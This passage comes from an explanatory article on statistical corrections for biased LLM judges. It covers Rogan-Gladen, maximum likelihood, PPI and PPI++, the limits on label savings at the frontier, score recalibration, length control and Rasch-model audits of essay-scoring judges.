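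Whether the correction helps also depends on how accurate the system is. The judge with a J of 0.6 has no bias when 75% of the answers are right. With this calibration set, its raw rate is more accurate than the corrected one for any system that is right between about 64% and 86% of the time. With 1,000 calibration items of each kind, that range shrinks to about 70–80%.

Lee and colleagues prove that the corrected rate has a smaller bias than the raw rate once the calibration set is large enough. For the judge with both rates at 0.6, about 30 labels are enough. But in the table, even with 200 labels, the corrected rate is typically more than twice as far from the truth as the raw rate, so a less biased method can still be a bad choice if it will only be used once or twice.

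Greiner's objection also applies to rankings. On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 3 Flash recovered the exact human ranking of the six chatbots in 0% of random splits before correction and 37% after. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the share rose from 7% to 40%, but for GPT-4.1 it fell from 86% to 46%. When Lee and colleagues used 40% of the votes for calibration instead of 10%, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, with 75% against 61% for the raw scores. Correction could change the order only because each chatbot had its own pair of error rates. Separate rates can fix a judge's favouritism, but they also add independent noise to each chatbot's score.

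The same problem occurs with more than two grades. The correction needs a table showing how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade, and it inverts that table as a matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale, with 200 calibration papers and a judge that avoided extreme grades. Correction raised the estimated number of "accept" papers from 157 to 195, close to the true number of 200. For "weak reject", where the true number was 300, it changed the estimate from 322 to 280 and more than tripled the standard error. A six-point scale has many more error rates to estimate than a pass-or-fail verdict, and each is estimated from fewer labels.

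Whether the raw rate is better depends on θ, which the developer doesn't know. The estimated bias, which is the raw rate minus the corrected rate, is nearly as noisy as the corrected rate. An interval around the raw rate doesn't account for the judge's bias, so someone who reports the raw rate because it is probably closer still needs the corrected interval to know how far off it could be.

### Putting bounds on a bad judge

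The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the labeled answers are a random sample from the system under test, the labels are also direct evidence about θ, which the estimator doesn't use. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of evidence and also limits how bad the judge can be.

Their method is a form of maximum likelihood. A computer searches for the values of θ, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed data most probable, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within set ranges. The data are six counts. Four come from the labeled answers, one for each combination of right or wrong from the human and the judge. The other two are the numbers of passes and fails among the answers that only the judge has seen.

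The ranges help when the two sets of answers disagree, for example when the judge passes a larger share of the unlabeled answers than of the labeled ones. The system may have done better on the unlabeled answers than the small labeled sample suggests, or the estimated error rates may be slightly off. The fit adjusts all three values to account for the difference, and the ranges limit how much it can change the error rates.

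The bounds can come from outside knowledge of the judge, but Shen and colleagues use 75% credible intervals calculated from the labeled answers. For a judge that passed 90 of 100 right answers and failed 70 of 100 wrong ones, the intervals would be about 0.86 to 0.93 for sensitivity and about 0.64 to 0.75 for specificity. More labels make the intervals narrower.

Formulas in the paper show how much there is to gain if the bounds shrink to single values. Take the running example with 200 randomly chosen human labels and 1,000 further answers that only the judge has scored:

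| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points |
| Maximum likelihood, no bounds | 2.9 points |
| Maximum likelihood, error rates known exactly | 2.0 points |

Even without bounds, maximum likelihood is more accurate with this judge than Rogan-Gladen is. It also beats human labels alone, even though the judge fails Lee and colleagues' test. Fixing the error rates helps further, but only if the fixed values are correct. If the developer fixes specificity at 0.75 when it is actually 0.70, the estimate is about two points too high, and the typical error is 3.0 points, slightly worse than with no bounds. Bounds are most useful when labels are scarce, because with ten times as much data of both kinds, the unbounded method's error would fall to 0.9 points, while the two-point bias from the wrong specificity would remain.

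The measured gains from bounds are modest. Shen and colleagues estimated how often a small classifier of toxic comments was wrong and how often the older chatbot Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. On both tasks, the bounds reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with leading methods that don't use them, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group increased the reduction to about 23% for the toxic comments and just over 30% for the unsafe answers. The largest gains came with the fewest labels. The method uses the same labels to set the bounds and to fit the model. The paper's theorems don't cover this reuse, so the support for these data-based bounds comes from the experiments.

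## Stretching a small set of human labels with many judge scores

Maximum likelihood gains precision by using each human label both to measure the judge's errors and as direct evidence about the system. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does the same with one subtraction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientific problems such as measuring deforestation in the Amazon, where model predictions are plentiful and expert labels are scarce. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt trace essentially the same idea to a 2018 paper by Chaganty, Mussman and Liang, who used it to correct automatic text metrics such as BLEU. The metrics of the time were so weak that using them improved precision only as much as having about 10% more labels would have.

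### Subtracting the judge's mean error

Suppose a system produces 1,200 answers. Humans label 200 of them, chosen at random, and the judge scores all 1,200. The calculation has three steps.

1. Average the judge's verdicts on the 1,000 unlabeled answers. It passes 660, or 66%.
2. Measure the judge's mean error on the 200 labeled answers. Humans mark 114 of them right (57%) and the judge passes 128 (64%), so the judge is seven points too generous.
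3. Subtract the mean error from the average: 66% − 7% = 59%.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. On average, the first step gives the judge's pass rate p, and the second gives p − θ, where θ is the true share of right answers. Subtracting the second from the first leaves θ, whatever p is. For example, if the human labels mark 57% of answers right and the judge passes everything, the measured error is 43 points. The estimate is then 100% minus 43 points, or 57%, the same as from the human labels alone. The correction also works without knowing why the judge errs. If the judge favours long answers, the measured error includes that bias, because a random sample has, on average, the same proportion of long answers as the full set.

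The argument fails if the labeled answers aren't a random sample of the answers being scored. Suppose the labels come from an older test set in which half the answers are right, while the new system is right 60% of the time. The judge, with its sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, overstates accuracy by ten points on the old set but only six on the new answers. PPI therefore gives 66% − 10% = 56%, which is four points too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses only the judge's error rates, would still give 60%.

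A developer can also spoil a random sample after drawing it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at where it disagrees with the sample's labels. The judge then fits the sampled items better than the rest, so the correction underestimates its error. Developing the prompt on separate items avoids this.

### Choosing how much weight the judge gets

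An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the running example, PPI has a standard error of 3.3 points, only slightly better than the 3.5 points from the 200 human labels alone. If the judge tossed a coin for each answer, the standard error would rise to 5.2 points, because the subtraction would add noise but no information.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found cases in their own data where PPI needed more labels than the standard method. When they replaced their deforestation model with a cruder one, PPI needed 40 labels to detect an effect that the standard method detected with 35. In a protein analysis with too few unlabeled examples, PPI needed 869 labels and the standard method needed 652.

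A refinement called PPI++, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic published later in 2023, gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = share that humans mark right + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabeled answers − judge's pass rate on labeled answers).

This is plain PPI when λ = 1, and it ignores the judge when λ = 0. In the example, the judge passes 66% of the unlabeled answers but only 64% of the labeled ones. This suggests that the labeled batch happens to be slightly worse than the rest, so the human figure of 57% should go up a little, by an amount that depends on λ. Any λ fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, because the judge's two pass rates are equal on average under random sampling.

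If judge scores are unlimited, the weight that minimizes the variance is

λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)].

For the running example, this is 0.24 × 0.6 / 0.2244, or about 0.64. Of every 66 answers the judge passes, 54 are right (82%), and of every 34 it fails, 6 are right (18%). The gap is 64 percentage points, so each extra pass corresponds to 0.64 of an extra right answer. With m labels and only n unlabeled answers, the judge's pass rate is uncertain, so the best weight is divided by 1 + m/n. Here the divisor is 1.2, which gives a λ of 0.53 and an estimate of 57% + 0.53 × 2% = 58.1%.

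When J is 0, λ is 0 as well, and the estimate falls back on the human labels. (When J is negative, so is λ, and the formula still works.)

The gain in precision depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For pass-or-fail verdicts ρ² equals λ × J with the λ of the formula above, which is 0.385 in the example. With unlimited judge scores, PPI++ removes that fraction of the variance, so 200 labels do the work of

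200 / (1 − 0.385) ≈ 325.

With 1,000 unlabeled answers, the human labels are as useful as about 294 would be on their own. At the earlier prices of about $5 per human comparison and $12 per 1,000 judgments by a leading model, about $14 of judging would replace about $470 of human work.

The table gives standard errors in percentage points for five judges. Each case uses 200 human labels on randomly chosen answers, 1,000 further answers scored by the judge, and a system that is right 60% of the time. Using the labels alone gives a standard error of 3.5 points.

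| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | λ | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 14 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 19 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 5.2 | 3.5 |

PPI++ doesn't make the estimate worse with any of these judges, but it helps only a little with the weak ones. With a J of 0.2, a thousand verdicts reduce the standard error by about a tenth of a point.

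### PPI++ against Rogan-Gladen

The order of the last three columns holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge with a positive J. They also proved that PPI++ with the best λ matches maximum likelihood, and that no other well-behaved method can have a smaller variance with the same pass-or-fail data. This is why PPI++ and the unbounded maximum-likelihood fit both have a standard error of 2.9 points in the running example. These results assume that the labeled answers are a random sample.

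Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 2,000 items, of which humans labeled between 1% and 10%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

They then turned to votes from Chatbot Arena, where users had compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals in 414 to 494 contests each. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and a random tenth of the votes served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths for the two judges and three rivals:

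| Method | Width of the interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 |
| Plain PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

PPI++ intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were hardly informative because they covered most of the range from 0 to 1. In three of the six cases, intervals around the judge's raw rate never contained the true win rate.

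The comparison doesn't include intervals computed from the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 votes, a textbook 90% interval would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, which is no wider than the PPI++ intervals. The judges' J values ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46, so their scores could add little information. On these data, PPI++ does better than Rogan-Gladen mainly because it doesn't divide by a small J, and a developer who already had the votes could have done about as well without a judge.

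PPI also works for graded scores. If the judge rates answers from 1 to 5, λ multiplies the average rating, which amounts to fitting a straight line from the judge's ratings to the human ones. Chen and colleagues simulated a case in which the true relationship was curved. The intervals from every PPI variant still had the right coverage, but they were narrower with a flexible curve than with a line. A poor fit widens the intervals but doesn't bias the estimate, so a developer can choose a curve without showing that it matches the true relationship.

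### Too few labels to set the weight

PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than the labels alone only when samples are large. The formula for λ contains θ, p and J, which the developer must estimate, usually from the same few labels. If the estimated λ is too high, the correction adds noise, as plain PPI does with a poor judge. Using the same labels to fit λ and to compute the final estimate also introduces a small bias.

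In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) tested PPI++ on more than 50,000 answers from several language models, each with a human label for whether the model had refused the request. They repeatedly drew a small labeled sample and 1,000 unlabeled answers, and estimated the refusal rate with and without the automatic labels. Compared with the human labels alone, PPI++ cut the average error by roughly 30% for some models but increased it by up to 20% for others.

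Eyre and Madras trace the failures to automatic labels that hardly vary. The denominator of the weight λ is the variance of the judge's verdicts, p(1 − p), so when this variance is close to zero, a small error in the numerator changes λ a lot. Such low variance is likely when the behaviour being measured is rare. If a model refuses 5% of requests, a random sample of 20 answers contains one refusal on average, and 36% of such samples contain none.

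Their remedy comes from ridge regression, a standard way to stabilize a regression on few data points. It adds a positive constant to the denominator, which pulls λ towards zero and gives more weight to the human labels. The developer chooses the constant by cross-validation, fitting λ on some of the labels and checking it on the rest. A second version replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve, which suits outcomes that are either 0 or 1. Both versions had about 10% less error than the labels alone in the comparison where PPI++ had 20% more. The relative gains were largest at around 20 labels. With more labels, the ridge version behaved like ordinary PPI++, while the S-shaped version sometimes did worse than the human labels alone once there were nearly as many of them as unlabeled answers.

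*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* turns these findings into rules for evalstats, a free Python package. The package also shrinks λ when labels are few, which loses a little statistical power when the judge is good. It doesn't report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels per system, and the paper recommends at least 30. The minimum of 15 is a judgment call based on simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at that sample size without losing power, and loosely on Eyre and Madras, who didn't propose a minimum.

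Perfect agreement in a small sample causes a different problem. If the judge matches all 30 human labels, its measured error has no variation, so PPI treats the judge as flawless. But a judge that errs on 5% of items would match all 30 labels about a fifth of the time. The paper suggests adding two imaginary items for each system, one that the judge scores too high and one that it scores too low, much as Lang and Reiczigel's interval adds imaginary verdicts.

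The paper also recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and giving up on the judge below 0.2. In its simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 multiplied the effective number of labels by about 1.5 when there were many more judge scores than labels, while a ρ² of 0.2 sometimes added almost nothing. The running example, at 0.385, is just short of the target. These cut-offs also depend on how much work the labels and the judge take. With 30 labels and 300 scored items in total, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of 17 labels. That is worth setting up a judge for if each label takes an expert an hour, but may not be if each takes a minute.

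A demonstration with real essays shows why the correction is needed. Six models from different providers scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their scores were averaged. Agreement with trained human raters was "substantial" by the usual convention, with a weighted kappa of 0.66. A standard test on the raw judge scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

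With 30 human scores per topic, the PPI-corrected test found no significant difference either (p = 0.31). Across 300 redraws of the labeled essays, the corrected test gave a significant result 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Combined with the judge scores, the 30 human scores per topic were as informative as about 47 human scores alone. Averaging six judges had not removed the bias, and without the correction, neither the high agreement nor the random choice of essays for checking would have revealed it.

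*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted PPI at Amazon to measure whether rewriting customers' queries improved search results. The method needed as few as 100 human-labeled queries, along with 10,000 unlabeled examples.

### Why labels go at most twice as far at the frontier

A better judge reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision, but the systems that developers most want to measure are often better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues studied judges that agree with the reference on at least half of a model's answers, but whose agreement rate is no higher than the model's accuracy. They proved that with such a judge, no unbiased method can reduce the number of randomly sampled labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited judge scores.

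The condition compares the judge's accuracy at judging with the model's accuracy at the task. A judge that meets it is no more capable than the model when judging is about as hard as doing the task, as when a judge marks a multiple-choice test by answering the questions itself.

Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to prove that no unbiased method can stretch the labels by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). PPI++ already achieves this factor when judge scores are unlimited. To complete the proof, they then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half under the condition.

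An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge agrees with the reference on 90% of its answers. The judge then makes ten errors in every hundred answers. These do the least harm if they are all of one kind, so suppose it fails all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. The 80 answers it passes are then all right, and half of the 20 it fails are right. The variance of the true label is zero among the passes and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 among the fails, which averages to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 over all hundred answers. Without the judge the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so a set of labels used with the judge gives the same precision as 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 times as many labels without it.

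When the judge errs at least as often as the model, its verdicts leave a variance of at least (1 − θ)/2 unexplained, where θ is the model's accuracy. The total variance is θ(1 − θ), so the judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 2θ. This limit is 1.8 for a model that is right 90% of the time, and it approaches 2 only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. The actual gain can be smaller. For example, a judge that passes everything agrees with the reference on 90% of this model's answers but doesn't increase the effective number of labels.

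The limit doesn't apply to the judge in the running example when the system is right 60% of the time, because the judge agrees with the reference on 82% of the answers. If the same judge scores a system that is right 90% of the time, it agrees on 88%, and the limit applies. The actual factor falls from 1.63 to 1.32, so 200 labels are equivalent to about 264 instead of 325. The judge is as good as before, but the better system makes fewer errors, so in every hundred answers the judge now catches seven wrong ones and wrongly fails nine right ones.

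The limit is much tighter when the model correctly answers every question the judge would, and some the judge wouldn't. On yes-or-no questions, the judge then marks all of the model's wrong answers as right, because it would give the same wrong answers itself. Adding its scores makes a set of human labels worth at most 1.125 times as many labels.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on models from 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor on MMLU, but not above 2 for the strongest models. The theorem doesn't depend on these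 models, but they are now far behind the frontier, so the results don't establish how often today's judges meet its condition.

The condition is least likely to hold where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Dorner and colleagues extend the proof to judges that err less often than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the model, the limit is 2/ε. A judge with half the model's error rate could make a set of labels as informative as one up to four times as large, and a judge with a tenth of the error rate could raise that to 20 times. Judges that can run a program's tests or consult a reference answer may err less often than the model, and so may a strong model that judges a cheap one.

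Choosing which answers to label can also help. The proof assumes that developers draw labels uniformly at random, but they can instead divide the answers by subject and apply PPI within each. A judge that is weaker than the model overall may still be stronger on some subjects. In practice, the factor rarely exceeded 2. It did so on six of the 57 MMLU subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, and on none when GPT-4 judged Claude.

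The theorem also assumes that the developer knows nothing about the judge's error rates except what the new labels show. If the rates were known exactly, Rogan-Gladen would need no new labels, and its error would shrink towards zero as the judge scored more answers. Shen and colleagues use a weaker form of this knowledge, bounds on the error rates. Getting around the theorem's limit this way depends on how accurate the earlier measurements of the error rates are.

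The proof also applies to human judges. If a majority vote of low-paid raters is less accurate than the model they are grading, their labels can at most double the effective size of a set of expert labels.

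## Recalibrating the scores of single items

Correcting an average leaves the individual verdicts unchanged. The Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the true 60% in the running example, but it doesn't show which 12 of the 66 passed answers are wrong or which 6 of the 34 failed ones are right. Anyone who has to decide about single answers needs a rule that corrects each score.

Such a rule can remove the bias and still leave the scores nearly useless for single items. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used a survey in which US workers had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses in the test set, while 33 versions of AI judges accepted anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9%. Recalibration largely removed the error in the average score, but the corrected scores explained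 at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings.

Each response had a rating from only one worker, so some of the unexplained variance is noise that no judge could predict. But the judges' scores also contained little information about the ratings. A simple regression on the words in each response, trained on 36,649 other ratings, matched the workers' ordering of pairs of responses almost as often as the best judge did (64.3% against 65.8%).

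### Shifts, lines and curves

**A constant shift** adds the same number to every score. That number is the average human score minus the average judge score on the calibration set. The method assumes the judge is equally severe with good and bad items. It needs few labels because only one number has to be estimated. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point, 25 labels give the shift a standard error of 0.2 points.

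Adding the same amount to every score can't spread out scores that bunch together. In Lyu and Thompson's data, GPT-OSS-120B's scores were only 0.12 points too high on average, but its acceptance rate was 17.3 percentage points too high because many of its scores lay close to the cutoff. A linear correction, a × score + b, can stretch or compress the scale as well as shift it.

**Temperature and Platt scaling** suit judges that report probabilities. Both work on the log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and assume that the true log odds are a linear function of the judge's. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant T. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. A probability of 0.5 never changes, so temperature scaling can't correct general leniency. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by a and adds b, so it can correct both overconfidence and general leniency.

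Suppose a judge gave one group of answers a 0.9 probability of being right and another group 0.5, when the true shares were 70% and 30%. A temperature of 2.6 turns the 0.9 into 0.7 but leaves the 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling with a = 0.77 and b = −0.85 gives 0.7 and 0.3, and it also works on ordinary scores, where it is logistic regression. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that logistic regression on a small number of human labels consistently beat the raw judgments in both accuracy and calibration.

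**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher judge score never means lower quality on average. It finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the human scores. Suppose the items a judge scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have average human scores of 1.8, 2.6, 2.4, 3.9 and 4.2, with equally many items at each judge score. The 2.6 and 2.4 are in the wrong order, so the method merges those two groups and gives both 2.5. The corrected scores have the same average as the human scores on the calibration set, but some items the judge scored differently are now tied.

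Isotonic regression needs more labels than fitting a line does, because each step depends mainly on its own few labels. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert scores to recalibrate AI judges that had graded diagnoses too strictly. Recalibration also shrank the gap between the best and worst models tested from 29% to 13%.

Collecting more than a few hundred human labels improves recalibration only slightly. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 recalibration methods on five datasets with five-point human ratings. Their preferred method, quantile matching, gives the judge's scores the same distribution as the human ratings. For example, if 30% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower, a 3 becomes the human rating at the 30th percentile. This cut the typical error from about 0.77 points to 0.53. For methods that fit all the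 labels at once, using ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%. After 200 labels, methods that learn from one label or small batch at a time had an error about 5–6% above their lowest.

The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.49 both before and after recalibration, as expected for maps that mostly preserve the order of scores. Every method did poorly on one dataset, BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own grading rubric. A single map assumes that a 4 means the same thing for every item, which is unlikely when the rubrics differ.

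### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

To undo a preference for long answers, a correction has to use each answer's length as well as its score. The best-known correction for length comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). On AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to be as detailed as possible.

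They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic(model + φ × tanh(d) + instruction).

The model term measures how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is. The length difference d is in standard deviations, and the tanh function makes its effect level off when the difference is large. Each model has its own coefficient φ, which measures how much length affects the verdict. With d set to zero, the formula predicts how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

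With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for that improvement is not strong (p = 0.07).

The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut weak answers down to a few characters, and the regression then attributes their losses to length. GPT-4 answers doctored in this way won 3.7% of comparisons before length control and 25.9% after it. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the latter figure to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also points out that the regression can estimate the effect of length only if each model has produced both short and long answers, and AlpacaEval doesn't check this.

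### When length is part of quality

Length control needs no human labels because it treats the whole effect of length as bias. But longer answers may also win because they are more complete. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared human and judge preferences for GPT-4 answers written under different instructions. The table gives the answers' win rates against the standard AlpacaEval baseline.

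| Instruction to GPT-4 | Humans | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rates were 3 to 5 points too high, but the length-controlled ones were off by 7 to 24 points. This is consistent with their better match with Chatbot Arena, because length control can improve a ranking of different models and still remove differences between one model's answers that people care about.

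Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. With this method, the judge and the humans differed by only about one point. However, the method measures whether an answer is good for its length, and a user may also care whether it is the right length.

A better target is to remove only the part of the length effect that is unrelated to quality. For maths problems, *One Bias After Another* (2026) defines this as length having no effect on the scores of equally correct answers. By that standard, some leading reward models (models that score answers during training) have been overcorrected and penalize correct answers for being wordy.

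*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for the same distinction by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. Claude slightly favored the unpadded answers and chose the complete answer over the shortened one 96% of the time. Three other judges also usually chose the complete answer (88–100%), but they preferred padded answers to unpadded ones. Removing the whole effect of length from those three judges' scores would remove their ability to recognize complete answers along with their bias toward padding.

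Evaluators can use human labels to decide how much of the effect of answer length to remove from a judge's scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) predicts the human label from the judge's score and the answer's length, then applies isotonic regression to the prediction. If people value the extra content in long answers, the fitted correction keeps that part of the effect. Including length in the prediction improved the ranking of systems.

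Without labels, a developer has to rely on an assumption. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to pull each of ten judges towards their consensus. The judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but the researchers concede that the method may reinforce any bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

### Many-facet Rasch measurement

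Exam boards have a similar problem with human raters, who differ in severity and rarely all grade the same work. Suppose a strict rater gives essay A a 6 and essay B a 4, while a lenient rater gives B a 7 and essay C an 8. C has the highest raw score, but the two scores for B suggest that the lenient rater scores three points higher. That rater would probably have given A a 9, which is higher than C's 8.

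Many-facet Rasch measurement makes this kind of adjustment for all raters and items at once. In the notation of Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, the model is

ln(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

P_k is the probability that an evaluator gives an item grade k on some criterion. θ is the item's quality, δ is the criterion's difficulty, α is the evaluator's severity, and the threshold τ_k reflects how hard it is to get from grade k − 1 to grade k. Each extra unit of severity divides the odds of getting grade k rather than grade k − 1 by about 2.7, whatever the item. Software finds the values of θ, δ, α and τ_k that best fit all the grades.

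If the evaluators grade overlapping sets of items, the model can estimate their relative severities without reference labels. It can't detect leniency they all share, though, so someone has to set the zero point with human scores.

The model assumes that each evaluator is equally severe on every item and criterion. Sachdeva and Boudol found that AI judges violate this assumption. They had nine AI models answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. A scale built from the AI models' answers alone ranked the comments much like one built from human answers (a correlation of 0.92). But the AI models had a much higher threshold than humans for calling a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal, so a single severity value per AI model would not correct those answers properly.

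In the Rasch tradition, analysts treat a poor fit like this as a finding about the judges or the questions and don't change the model to accommodate it. Other analysts add parameters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes versions that allow for shifts in severity and for different ways of using the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to human and AI ratings of summaries, and checks the size of the prediction errors and whether the estimates reliably tell the summaries apart.

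### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The most thorough test of these ideas on AI judges is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), an audit of essay scoring. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, ENEM, and eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English school essays. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times. The audit cost about $460 in model fees.

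The judges differed widely in severity. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation would learn almost nothing about its severity. On the English essays, two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it.

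Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity with a many-facet Rasch model. The model fitted poorly because each judge's scores on ENEM's five criteria were too similar to count as separate evidence. But simple averages gave the same order of severity, so the main finding doesn't depend on the model.

The judges' severity also sometimes varied with essay quality instead of being a constant offset. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were relatively lenient with weak essays and relatively harsh with strong ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

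After the registered analyses, Sunkavalli tested several corrections on the ENEM essays. The table shows the average judge's root-mean-square error on new essays, with 100 human-scored essays as the calibration set.

| Correction | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Constant shift | 160 |
| Straight line | 154 |
| Matching percentiles | 178 |

The constant shift had an error of 167 points with 10 human-scored essays and 162 with 30, so most of the gain came from the first ten. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' average correlation with them is 0.515, so the best possible straight line has an error of about 180 × √(1 − 0.515²) = 154 points. 100 human-scored essays are already enough to reach that error, so more labels would hardly help.

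Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for percentile matching to overfitting, but the correlation alone can explain it. Corrected scores that vary as much as the human ones have an expected error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)) = 177 points, however many labels there are. Percentile matching is essentially the same as the quantile matching that did well for Subasic and colleagues, who measured absolute error on a five-point scale. Matching gives a realistic spread of scores, but fitting a straight line is safer when large errors on single items would do serious harm.

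With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction, the worst result among the low-cost judges. Shifting its scores by a constant based on 100 essays cut this to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified 26% of the essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges should make such decisions unassisted.

A breakdown of the variance in the ENEM scores explains what remained. Differences between essays and their topics accounted for about 60% of the variance, differences in the judges' severity for 16.7%, disagreement between judges about particular essays for 14.3%, and variation between repeated runs for 7.8%. A shift removes the differences in severity, and averaging repeated runs removes the run-to-run variation, but neither reduces the disagreement about particular essays.

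Repeated calls therefore made the scores more stable without making them accurate. Nine of the judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. But the registered prediction that repeated scoring would be as accurate as a second trained human was wrong. The best judge had a smaller error than the second human on only one of the four English sets.

Two other registered tests gave little cause for concern. Adjusting for severity did not demonstrably change which judges agreed best with humans. The judges at first seemed to show more "halo" than trained raters, meaning that their overall impression influenced their scores on separate criteria. But when Sunkavalli compared judges and humans on the same essays and criteria, the judges showed less halo. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo.

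### Who is flagged for depression

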